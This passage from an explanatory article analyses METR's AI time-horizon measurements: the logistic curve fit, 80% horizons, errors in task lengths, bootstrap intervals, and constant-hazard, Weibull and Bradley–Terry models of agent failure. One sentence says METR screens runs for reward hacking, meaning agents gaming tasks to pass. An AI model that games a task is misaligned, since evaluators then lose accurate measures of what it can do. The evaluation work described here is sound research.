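That rate gives a rough estimate of what longer tasks would cost. METR needs about seven attempts at each task to get three or four successes when half of all attempts fail.

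| Length of the task | Human hours for seven attempts | Cost per task | Cost of 30 such tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 56 | $3,400 | $100,000 |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 280 | $17,000 | $500,000 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 1,170 | $70,000 | $2.1 million |

These figures assume that a failed attempt lasts as long as a successful one. Attempts that people abandon early would cost less, but people would probably fail more often at a month-long task than at a one-day task. METR would also have to find skilled professionals who could spare a month to repeat work that someone else had already done.

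As models improve, METR needs longer tasks to measure them. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, and METR needs tasks eight times as long to find the point where the best agents begin to fail. Timing people on the same number of tasks would then take eight times as many hours. METR can avoid paying for most of those hours by estimating task lengths, as it did for most of the longest tasks in TH1.1, but lengths are hardest to estimate for tasks that nobody has finished under observation.

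METR can use a scoring program on any number of agents once it is written, but when people do the scoring, they have to spend time on every attempt. With six attempts per task, ten models produce 60 submissions for each task, and a submission that represents a week of human work may take hours to judge. Even before TH2, METR warned on its results page that it might skip some models entirely because of its limited capacity.

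## How success at every length becomes one time horizon

### Fitting the curve

METR has each agent attempt every task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues give an approximate number because a few runs broke down for technical reasons. The procedure on METR's results page calls for six attempts. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for reward hacking, and several people review the suspicious runs. METR then scores every run as a pass or a fail, which gives each agent a success rate on each task, such as five out of eight.

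METR fits a curve that predicts these success rates from the lengths of the tasks:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | The predicted probability that the agent succeeds at the task |
| *t* | The task's length, meaning the time a skilled human needs for it |
| *h* | The agent's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as *t* |
| β | The slope, or how quickly the agent's success falls as tasks get longer |
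| log | The natural logarithm |
| σ | The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 |

METR already has a rating for each task's length, *t*, so the fit estimates only *h* and β for each agent. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel. The logistic function of zero is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon.

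The formula is easier to read as odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^β

The predicted odds of success depend only on the ratio of the horizon to the task length. Each doubling of the length divides the odds by 2^β, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. METR's results only partly support this assumption.

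To choose *h* and β, METR looks for the pair of values that makes the agent's actual results most probable. In practice this means adding up the following quantity over all tasks and finding the values that make the total as large as possible:

*w* × [*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)]

*S* is the agent's observed success rate on the task, and *w* is the task's weight, which is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Because *S* is an average, extra attempts at a task do not give it more weight. METR fits each agent separately, so adding a new model does not change the horizons of older ones.

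The logarithms in this sum penalise confident mistakes heavily. If the curve predicts 50% success on a task and the agent fails, the failure lowers the total by 0.7. If the curve predicts 99.9%, the same failure lowers it by 6.9. A few failures on tasks that look very easy can therefore strongly affect the fit.

### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

The same two numbers give the task length for any other success rate. At 80% success the odds are four to one, so (*h*/*t*)^β must equal 4. Solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

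*t* = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

For a general success rate *p*, the term 1/4 becomes 1/*p* − 1.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, because 4 to the power of 1/0.86 is about 5 and 60 divided by 5 is 12. Each doubling of task length cuts the agent's odds of success by about 45%.

| Task length | Odds of success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
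| 10 seconds | 158 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 0.55 to 1 | 36% |
| 8 hours | 0.17 to 1 | 14% |

The slope is typical of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested. The models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1.

The time horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. The example agent's 95% horizon is about two minutes, a length at which METR has hardly any tasks, and its 99% horizon is 17 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve therefore can't give a dependable figure for the task length at which an agent almost never fails.

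An agent's chance of passing a particular task can be far from 50% even when the predicted rate is 50%, as GPT-5's record on tasks of about two hours showed. If the chance were 50%, eight independent runs would all have the same result less than 1% of the time. Fithian and his co-author, Drew Nguyen, calculated that if the fitted curves were right and all runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all fails. The actual figure was 83%. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore likely to fail it again, so repeating the task adds less information than trying a different one.

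### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

An agent's results on easy tasks affect the fit for hard ones. Suppose an agent attempts four-minute, one-hour and eight-hour tasks, and the three groups have equal weight in the fit. If it passes 90% of its attempts at the one-hour tasks and 55% at the eight-hour tasks, its fitted horizons still depend on how well it does on the four-minute tasks.

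| Success on four-minute tasks | Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.05 | 9.4 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 95% | 0.68 | 12.8 hours | 1.6 hours |

The agent with the worse record gets the longer 50% horizon. The steeper curve predicts 99.4% success on four-minute tasks, or about one failure in 180 attempts, so it would fit a record of one failure in 20 poorly. A flatter curve fits those failures better. But to stay close to the results at one hour and eight hours, it has to cross 50% at a longer task length, where the example has no tasks to constrain it.

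METR demonstrated the effect in March 2026 by taking Claude Opus 4.6's real results and changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this only improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

The formula for the 80% horizon implies that Opus 4.6's slope rose from about 0.6 to more than 0.9. The original and altered curves cross between five and six hours. The altered curve predicts more success on shorter tasks and less on longer ones. The change had no comparable effect on any other model's 50% horizon. METR thinks this is because Opus 4.6's horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at longer lengths.

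Failures on easy tasks matter a lot, yet METR can drop the atomic actions and change the horizons by less than 10%. This is probably because most of those failures are on other easy tasks. Strong models pass nearly all of the atomic actions, as their fitted curves predict. Even Opus 4.6's flat curve predicts a success rate of about 99% on a ten-second task, so dropping the atomic actions removes few results that differ from the predictions. The atomic actions also carry less than a fifth of the total weight, although they make up 29% of the tasks, because they belong to only five large families.

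The 15-minute test also covered the short HCAST tasks, which take people between one and 15 minutes. If Opus 4.6's unexpected failures are mostly on these tasks, METR's test erased those failures, but dropping SWAA did not.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting method mistakenly made its curves too flat. It applied a penalty that grew with the square of β, which pulled every slope slightly towards zero. Statisticians use such penalties, known as regularisation, to keep estimates away from extreme values. When METR corrected the mistake, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

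METR also tried other ways of fitting the curve. One caps predicted success at 99.5%, on the grounds that people also fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. Others either measure error in a way that gives a single surprising failure less weight or average the success rates of tasks of similar length. Another keeps the logistic curve but gives all models the same slope, so that a model's failures on easy tasks cannot flatten its curve.

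For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varies by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable versions of the curve, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about two. Most versions give a lower 50% horizon and a higher 80% horizon than METR's standard curve.

METR compared the versions by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. The version with a common slope did best on both measures of error, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours. This is a good reason to doubt the 12-hour figure, although eight hours is still well within that figure's uncertainty range.

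### Whether the scale is even

Kwa and colleagues describe the logistic fit as fairly good except for the jump in success rates between the atomic actions and the HCAST tasks. A logistic curve can't drop suddenly at one length, so it predicts too little success for tasks just under one minute, too much for tasks just over it, or both.

The jump largely determines the horizon of a weak model such as GPT-3.5. For a strong model, it probably helps flatten the curve. Such a model's failures on HCAST tasks of a few minutes look surprising next to its near-perfect record on the atomic actions, even if the HCAST tasks are much harder than the difference in length suggests.

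Fithian tested the whole scale in October 2026. His analysis keeps the logistic function but replaces the logarithm of the task length with a flexible curve called a spline, which consists of smoothly joined pieces. The spline can rise quickly, rise slowly or level off, but it can't fall. All 26 AI systems share one spline, so it shows how difficulty for AI in general depends on human time:

*p* = σ(α − β*f*(log *t*))

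Here α is the system's ability, *f* is the spline and β is a slope that all the systems share. If every doubling of task length made a task harder by the same amount, *f* would be a straight line. It was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes.

Time horizons between three and 30 minutes are unstable because success rates barely fall across that range. An agent that passes half of the three-minute tasks passes nearly half of the 30-minute ones, so a slight improvement is enough to move its 50% horizon from three minutes to 30.

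Fithian's corrections are largest for six systems, mostly from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons METR's method estimates at 2 to 15 minutes. Some of his estimates for these systems fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, his curves nearly match the logistic ones, so the flat stretch explains little of the uncertainty about Opus 4.6.

To check that the spline was not just following noise, Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The spline beat the common-slope logistic curve on all 12 of his measures of accuracy. A more elaborate version, which gives each task its own difficulty and allows repeated runs to resemble one another, also beat it on all 12. The improvement came mainly from the systems in the middle of the range. For most individual systems it was too small to distinguish from chance, so the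 evidence for the flat stretch comes from all the systems together.

Fithian also plotted the abilities, α, without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, they matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than his own corrected horizons did. METR's chart is therefore a good record of how the agents' overall ability on the suite has grown, but the conversion of that ability into minutes is its weak point.

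The straight parts of the spline give little evidence about the difficulty of tasks longer than those in TH1.1. Fithian points out that difficulty could level off again beyond 30 hours or start to climb faster, and that METR's usual checks on the logistic curve would not reveal either change. This matters for TH2, whose longest tasks take well over 30 hours.

### Errors in the task lengths

METR's fit treats every task length as exact. To estimate the error in these lengths, METR compared different people's times on the same task, and compared its early estimates with the times it later measured. About 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's presumed true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. A task that METR estimates at 16 hours could therefore easily be a four-hour task.

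Random errors of this size tend to lengthen the 50% horizons of the strongest models and shorten the 80% horizons of nearly all models. Tasks at the top of the scale are there partly because their ratings happen to be too high. When a strong agent solves a four-hour task rated at 16 hours, its horizon rises more than it should. A hard task with too short a rating ends up among the easy ones, where a failure lowers the agent's 80% horizon.

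METR's simplest correction treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Some of them stayed above eight hours, which suggests that a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths are not responsible for the long horizons.

The second correction uses SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR added extra random errors to the task lengths and refitted the curve, repeating this 200 times at each of several noise levels. It then followed the trend backwards to estimate what the horizon would be with no errors in the task lengths. The corrected estimates for Opus 4.6 depend less on the choice of curve than the uncorrected ones do.

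| Curve | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | +9% |
| At most 99.5% success | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 1 h 25 min | +11% |
| Same slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | −6% |

All three corrected 50% horizons lie between seven and eight hours, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they depend on the same extrapolation. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 50% horizon rose by between 0% and 150%, so the direction of the correction is more certain than its size.

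Counting people's failed attempts would instead lengthen the horizons. ErnestScribbler found this in a reanalysis of 29 November 2026, which also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The doubling time is more stable because it depends on ratios between horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as its rating, every horizon doubles, but the growth from one model to the next stays the same. An error changes the doubling time only if it affects long and short tasks differently. Random noise in the ratings does this to some extent. METR found that correcting for it did not substantially change the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, but cut the standard estimate for Opus 4.6 by more than a third. Some of the apparent acceleration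 in early 2026 may therefore come from noisy ratings of the longest tasks.

### Intervals and the newest estimates

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a resampling technique called the bootstrap. It draws a random set of task families from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It fits the curve to this sample to get a time horizon, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the horizons form the interval.

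This procedure shows how the result might have differed with a somewhat different set of tasks, which METR considers the main source of uncertainty. It also explains the lopsided interval for Opus 4.6, which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives more exactly as 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 failed only a limited number of the longest tasks, and when a random draw leaves out many of those failures, too few remain to keep the estimated time horizon from reaching several days.

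A few tasks noticeably affected the estimate. When METR used only its private tasks, the 50% horizons of most models changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from excluding the public RE-Bench problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%.

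Training on published solutions could produce such a result. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR notes that Opus 4.6 is generally strong at problems that require an optimised result, as the RE-Bench problems do, so its high scores may well be genuine. Even so, a suite with a few more or fewer optimisation problems would have given it a quite different horizon.

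The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is so wide that it is hard to tell how fast progress was in early 2026. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The leading model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon of 12 hours would mean a doubling every two months. If its horizon was instead 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, there was almost no progress.

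Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Lee was more cautious and wrote that nobody could yet tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. He quoted a tweet by David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The long-run trend is more reliable than any single estimate. METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of successive leading models' horizons, plotted against their release dates. If the suite contains unusually easy long tasks, all the models' horizons rise together and the slope hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the individual points because they found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models can complete.

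The choice of success rate also made little difference to the doubling time. In the first suite, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. The two doubling times can stay this close only while the slopes of the models' curves stay roughly the same. For Opus 4.6, the standard curve gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 12-hour 50% horizon. Earlier models' 50% horizons were four to six times their 80% horizons. Opus 4.6's lead over its predecessors is therefore smaller at 80% than at 50%, unless failures on easy tasks have made its curve too flat.

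If the best horizon kept doubling every 131 days, the TH1.1 rate for models since 2023, it would roughly quadruple in the nine months after Opus 4.6, from 12 hours to about 50 by November 2026. Given the interval for Opus 4.6, the result could be anywhere from about 23 hours to about 280. All of these values are above the 16-hour limit for reliable measurements on TH1.1. METR announced that limit on 8 May 2026, the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to the chart.

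Newsroom America reports that METR, using the longer tasks of TH2, found in its 20 November update that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgment tasks than at coding. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which was one of the judgment tasks. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on the earlier chart as four months, which matches the rate since 2023, whereas METR first reported seven months for the whole period since 2019.

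## Does success fall as if a long task were a row of short steps?

METR's logistic curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer, but doesn't explain why. METR hypothesizes that agents have trouble stringing actions together, which would make longer tasks harder because they contain more steps and so more chances to fail. In its simplest form, this hypothesis predicts the shape of the curve, which can be checked against METR's results.

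### The independent-steps model

Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, and let *p* now stand for the agent's step accuracy, the probability that it gets one step right. If the steps are independent and a single error ruins the task, the agent gets through two steps with probability *p* × *p*, and through all *n* with probability

*s* = *p*^*n*

Taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which success has fallen to a chosen rate *s*:

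*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula as Proposition 1 of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They offer it as an illustration and don't claim that real agents behave this way. They assume that step accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake, but in their experiments step accuracy changed as the task went on.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
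|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 98% | 11 | 34 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |

Raising the per-step success rate *p* from 98% to 99% doubles the 50% length, which is the number of steps an agent can complete in a row half the time. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% multiplies that length by ten. When *p* is close to 1, ln *p* is almost exactly −(1 − *p*), so the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the per-step failure rate, and halving the failure rate doubles the length. An extra tenth of a percentage point adds seven or eight steps for an agent at 99%, but less than a tenth of a step for an agent at 90%.

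Sinha and colleagues point out that, under the formula, improvements in step accuracy compound over a long task just as errors do. To go from one step to two at 50% success, an agent has to raise its step accuracy from 50% to 71%, but to go from 64 steps to 128, it only has to raise it from 98.9% to 99.5%. The length of task an agent can do could therefore keep doubling while its scores on short tasks hardly change. People often cite the formula as bad news for language models because even small errors compound. Sinha and colleagues mention a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" from a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which made similar assumptions.

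Every model since GPT-4 has scored between 97% and 100% on the atomic actions in METR's suite, while time horizons have grown from minutes to hours. Treating a long task as a row of short steps predicts this pattern, but the pattern would also appear if the atomic actions were too easy to show any improvement.

### A half-life for agents

METR's tasks don't come divided into steps, so *n* can't be determined from the data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a version of the model that needs only the task's length. He borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of task length given no failure so far.

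The simplest possibility is that the hazard rate is constant. Success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount:

*s* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time and *h* is the 50% time horizon. A radioactive substance decays in the same way, so Ord calls *h* the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

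In this version, the steps can differ in length and difficulty. An hour of work might be six 10-minute parts, or one 20-minute part and forty 1-minute parts. The prediction is the same as long as the chance of completing each part depends only on how long it takes a human.

Ord also uses the model to explain why an agent with a one-day time horizon can't do two days' work just as reliably by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 50% chance of finishing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

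METR's logistic curve has two adjustable numbers for each agent, the horizon and the slope, while Ord's model has only one, the half-life. Ord's model therefore makes predictions that the logistic curve does not. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon for every agent, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, the horizons at all success rates should double every seven months. METR found nearly the same doubling time for the 50% and 80% horizons.

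Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. Overall, they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, though better for some agents and worse for others. He considered this a point in favour of the exponential model, which is simpler. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. An exponential curve implies a ratio of 0.32, which Ord judged close enough given the noise in the data.

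Taken together, though, the agents seem to fit a constant hazard rate less well. Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts a ratio of about three. Random noise should put some agents' ratios above the prediction and some below, but all the ratios are above it. The gap is even larger for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon.

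Ord noticed that the model also fits people poorly. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they should have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes. He also gave a possible statistical explanation. The human data pools people of different ability, and their average success falls more slowly than an exponential curve even if each person's success falls exponentially.

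Ord presented the constant hazard rate as a rough approximation and a baseline for other models to improve on. He had not made a proper statistical comparison with METR's curve, and he asked for one.

### From atomic actions to a time horizon

SWAA scores allow a crude test of the independent-steps model on real agents. Suppose each atomic action is a typical step and takes a person five seconds. The first version of GPT-4 got 98% of the actions right. At that accuracy, its predicted success rate falls to 50% after 34 steps, which take a person just under three minutes. METR estimates GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes in TH1.1. Its estimate in the first suite was about 5.4 minutes, according to the curve coefficients that Jacob Hilton lists in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*.

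The table repeats this rough calculation, which comes from neither METR nor Ord, for five other models. The last column uses METR's curves for the first suite.

| Model | SWAA score | Horizon predicted from five-second steps | METR's estimate, TH1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 8 seconds | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1.1 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| GPT-4, first version | 98% | 2.9 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
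| GPT-4, November 2023 | 97% | 1.9 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98% | 2.9 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

The predictions are of the right order of magnitude, which is better than one might expect from a guessed step length and a test about file names. But the agreement is not an independent test of the model, because METR's estimates depend partly on the same SWAA scores. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, which passed almost no other tasks, the estimates depend almost entirely on those scores. Any sensible curve through a 65% success rate at a few seconds will cross 50% at slightly longer tasks, whatever the reason for the failures.

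GPT-4's horizon depends more on the longer tasks, so the comparison is more informative for GPT-4, but a small change in score can change the prediction a lot. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored one point lower than the first version, a difference of about one item. That lowers the prediction by a third, although METR's estimate for the November version was higher.

Guessing also inflates the scores. If all the items had four choices, a score of 98% would mean that GPT-4 knew about 97.3% of the answers, and the predicted horizon would drop from 2.9 minutes to 2.1. The assumed step length matters even more. METR aimed for atomic actions of two to 15 seconds, and steps of those lengths give GPT-4 a predicted horizon of 1.1 to 8.6 minutes.

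The calculation is not useful for stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 100% is rounded, so its true step accuracy could be as low as 99.5%, which would give a horizon of about 11 minutes. A one-hour horizon would require a step accuracy of 99.9%. To reach the 12 hours estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, an agent could make only about one uncorrected error in 12,500 steps. Because 66 questions are too few to distinguish these rates, recent models' scores are compatible with any horizon above about 11 minutes.

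### A hazard rate that falls

The statistical comparison that Ord had asked for came in a blog post by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton (2026) thought a constant hazard rate was implausible because living things don't have one. Newborns are at high risk, and those who survive infancy then have many years of low risk before old age. He refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the hazard rate change:

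*s* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If the shape parameter *k* is 1, the model reduces to Ord's half-life model. The hazard rate rises with task length if *k* is above 1, as it does for machine parts that wear out, and falls if *k* is below 1. With *k* = 0.6, each doubling of task length lowers the hazard rate by about a quarter.

Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every AI model and for people, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and people at about 0.37. Better models had lower hazard rates at every length, but their values of *k* were no lower than those of weaker models. Hamilton warns that he had little data for estimating two related numbers per model, especially for early models that failed almost everything.

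The results changed Ord's mind. On 4 February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a half-life. He was convinced because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low, more human value of *k*, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was ordinary. Instead, its *k* was similar to that of other agents, and its overall hazard rate was similar to that of people. This puzzled Ord, who thought the noise in any one model's results might explain it.

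The Weibull curve has not proved better than METR's logistic curve. Hamilton compared their fit using a standard score, and the Weibull scored better for seven AI models and the logistic for the other seven. The logistic did slightly better in a combined analysis. In METR's later test on left-out task families, the Weibull did about as well as most versions of the logistic.

The curves nearly coincide in the middle of the range and separate at the ends. The table shows each curve's predictions at several multiples of the 50% horizon. The logistic slope of 0.86 is the average for the 14 AI models in Hilton's list. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is almost the same slope in different units.

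| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.86 | Weibull, *k* = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the horizon | 99.3% | 96% | 98% | 88% |
| 1/10 of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 88% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times the horizon | 25% | 35% | 36% | 41% |
| 8 times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 14% | 22% |

At eight times the horizon, an agent with a constant hazard rate would succeed once in 256 attempts. The Weibull curve predicts a success rate of about 9%, and the logistic curve about 14%. METR has many results at such lengths for weak and middling models, so it can easily rule out the constant hazard rate. Choosing between the other two curves would take far more tasks.

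OpenAI's estimates of its agents' success on internal research tasks also fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate predicts. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. At a constant hazard rate, they would complete 21% of tasks twice as long, since 0.46 squared is 0.21, but OpenAI reports 35%. The March figures show a similar gap, with 5% predicted and 13% reported. The estimates are OpenAI's own, but they don't depend on METR's tasks or human times.

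The curves' disagreement about short tasks may matter more in practice. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard rate gives a 99% horizon of 52 seconds, the logistic curve gives 17 seconds, and the Weibull curve gives three seconds. In the fits to METR's data, Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic curve's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart where failures are as rare as one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks, whereas TH1.1 has 228 tasks of all lengths.

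### Why the hazard rate might fall

Hamilton reads his result as a sign that agents "get better over time" during a task. The title of Ord's update also describes hazard rates that decline as a task goes on. METR's data can't show this directly, because its scoring programs record only whether an agent passed the whole task. They don't record when it went wrong, the way a medical survival study records when each patient dies. The hazard rate in these analyses comes from comparing short tasks with different, longer ones. Hamilton notes that a task's length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in this data.

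Recovery from errors is the most encouraging explanation. An agent that runs its tests, sees a failure and fixes the cause has not failed the task. But recovery by itself doesn't stop success from falling exponentially. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2% of steps and repairs three-quarters of its mistakes. Its effective failure rate is 0.5% per step, so its horizon grows from 34 steps to 138, but the decline is still exponential. For the hazard rate to fall, the agent would have to repair a larger share of its mistakes in longer tasks. That could happen if long tasks give it more chances to notice an early mistake.

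The hard parts of a task may also come early. An agent has to understand the instructions, find the files and get the software running before it can do anything else. If it fails at this stage in 30% of tasks and has a half-life of two hours afterwards, its 50% horizon is 58 minutes. At eight times that length it still succeeds about 5% of the time, 12 times as often as an agent with the same horizon and a constant hazard rate. This would also fit the abrupt drop in success at one minute, where the first tasks that need setup appear. Hamilton suggests that people, too, rarely fail later if they understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes.

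A third explanation is that some kinds of work are harder per minute than others, and the success curve averages over all of them. Nguyen and Fithian define the curve as the expected success on tasks drawn at random from those of a given length. An average of several exponential curves always falls more slowly than a single exponential, so the hazard rate seems to decline even if it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

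For example, suppose that half of the tasks at every length are hard and the other half are easy. If an agent's half-life is 20 minutes on the hard tasks and two hours and 40 minutes on the easy ones, its 50% horizon on the whole set is 48 minutes.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average | Constant hazard, same horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 66% | 95% | 80% | 84% |
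| 48 minutes | 19% | 81% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 h 36 min | 4% | 66% | 35% | 25% |
| 3 h 12 min | 0.1% | 44% | 22% | 6% |
| 6 h 24 min | 0.0% | 19% | 9% | 0.4% |

Beyond an hour and a half, nearly all successes come from the easy kind of task, so the average falls at that kind's slower rate. From the horizon upwards, the averages nearly match a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6, which gives 50%, 35%, 20% and 9% at these lengths. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the agent becomes more dependable as it works, although its hazard rate is constant in every task. Below the horizon, the average in the example falls more slowly than the Weibull curve. A wider range of difficulty would bring the two curves closer together.

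METR's tasks vary in difficulty even when they are the same length. On many two-hour tasks, GPT-5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt, which could not have happened if all tasks of that length were equally hard for it. OpenAI's research tasks also vary in difficulty, since its agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work.

Errors in the human times add to the mixture. If an agent has a half-life of one hour, its predicted success rate on tasks that METR rates at eight hours is 0.4%. But if half of those tasks really take four hours and the other half take 16, the agent will pass about 3% of them, nearly all from the four-hour group. By METR's own figures, an estimated task length is typically off by about a factor of two. Some of the gap between *k* = 1 and Hamilton's values may therefore come from errors in the ratings rather than from how agents fail.

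Hamilton's finding that *k* did not change as models improved also fits the mixture best. All the models attempted the same suite, so they faced the same spread of difficulty and the same rating errors. If *k* measured the ability to recover from mistakes, we would expect 2025 models to have lower values than 2023 models, since GPT-4 often repeated an action that had just failed. METR's finding that its logistic curve predicts best when all models share one slope also supports the mixture explanation.

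The low human value of 0.37 is weaker evidence than it seems that people have a special talent for recovery. The human results combine tasks of different difficulty, as the agents' do, but also people of different ability. In February 2026, Ord still thought that people and agents differed in an important way on long tasks. Establishing this would take enough attempts by the same person to fit a curve for each individual, and METR has only a few human attempts at each task.

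### Length as a rating of difficulty

Hilton starts instead from the intuition that a longer task has more parts and so is more likely to include an especially hard one. In his model, whether an agent succeeds depends only on the hardest part, not on a separate risk of failure at each step.

He turns this into a contest. The task draws a number of random values in proportion to its length, and the agent draws a number of values in proportion to its ability. The agent succeeds if the largest value of all is one of its own. Every value is equally likely to be the largest, so the agent's chance equals its share of the draws. If *h* stands for the agent's draws and *t* for the task's, then

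*s* = *h*/(*h* + *t*)

The odds of success are *h* to *t*. Statisticians call this a Bradley–Terry model and use it to rank competitors. Chess ratings work much the same way, but put players' strengths on a logarithmic scale. Here, the task's length *t* is its strength as an opponent, and the agent's time horizon *h* is the agent's strength. An agent whose horizon is twice a task's length should succeed two times out of three.

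The formula is METR's logistic curve with a slope of exactly 1. METR chose the logistic shape because it described the results fairly well, while Hilton's model explains the shape and predicts the slope. Hilton tested the prediction on METR's fits for 14 AI models and found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13, 12 of them below 1. He expected values slightly below 1 because errors in the task lengths flatten the curve. The penalty that METR mistakenly applied until March 2026 would have lowered these slopes a little further. The slope for people was 0.56.

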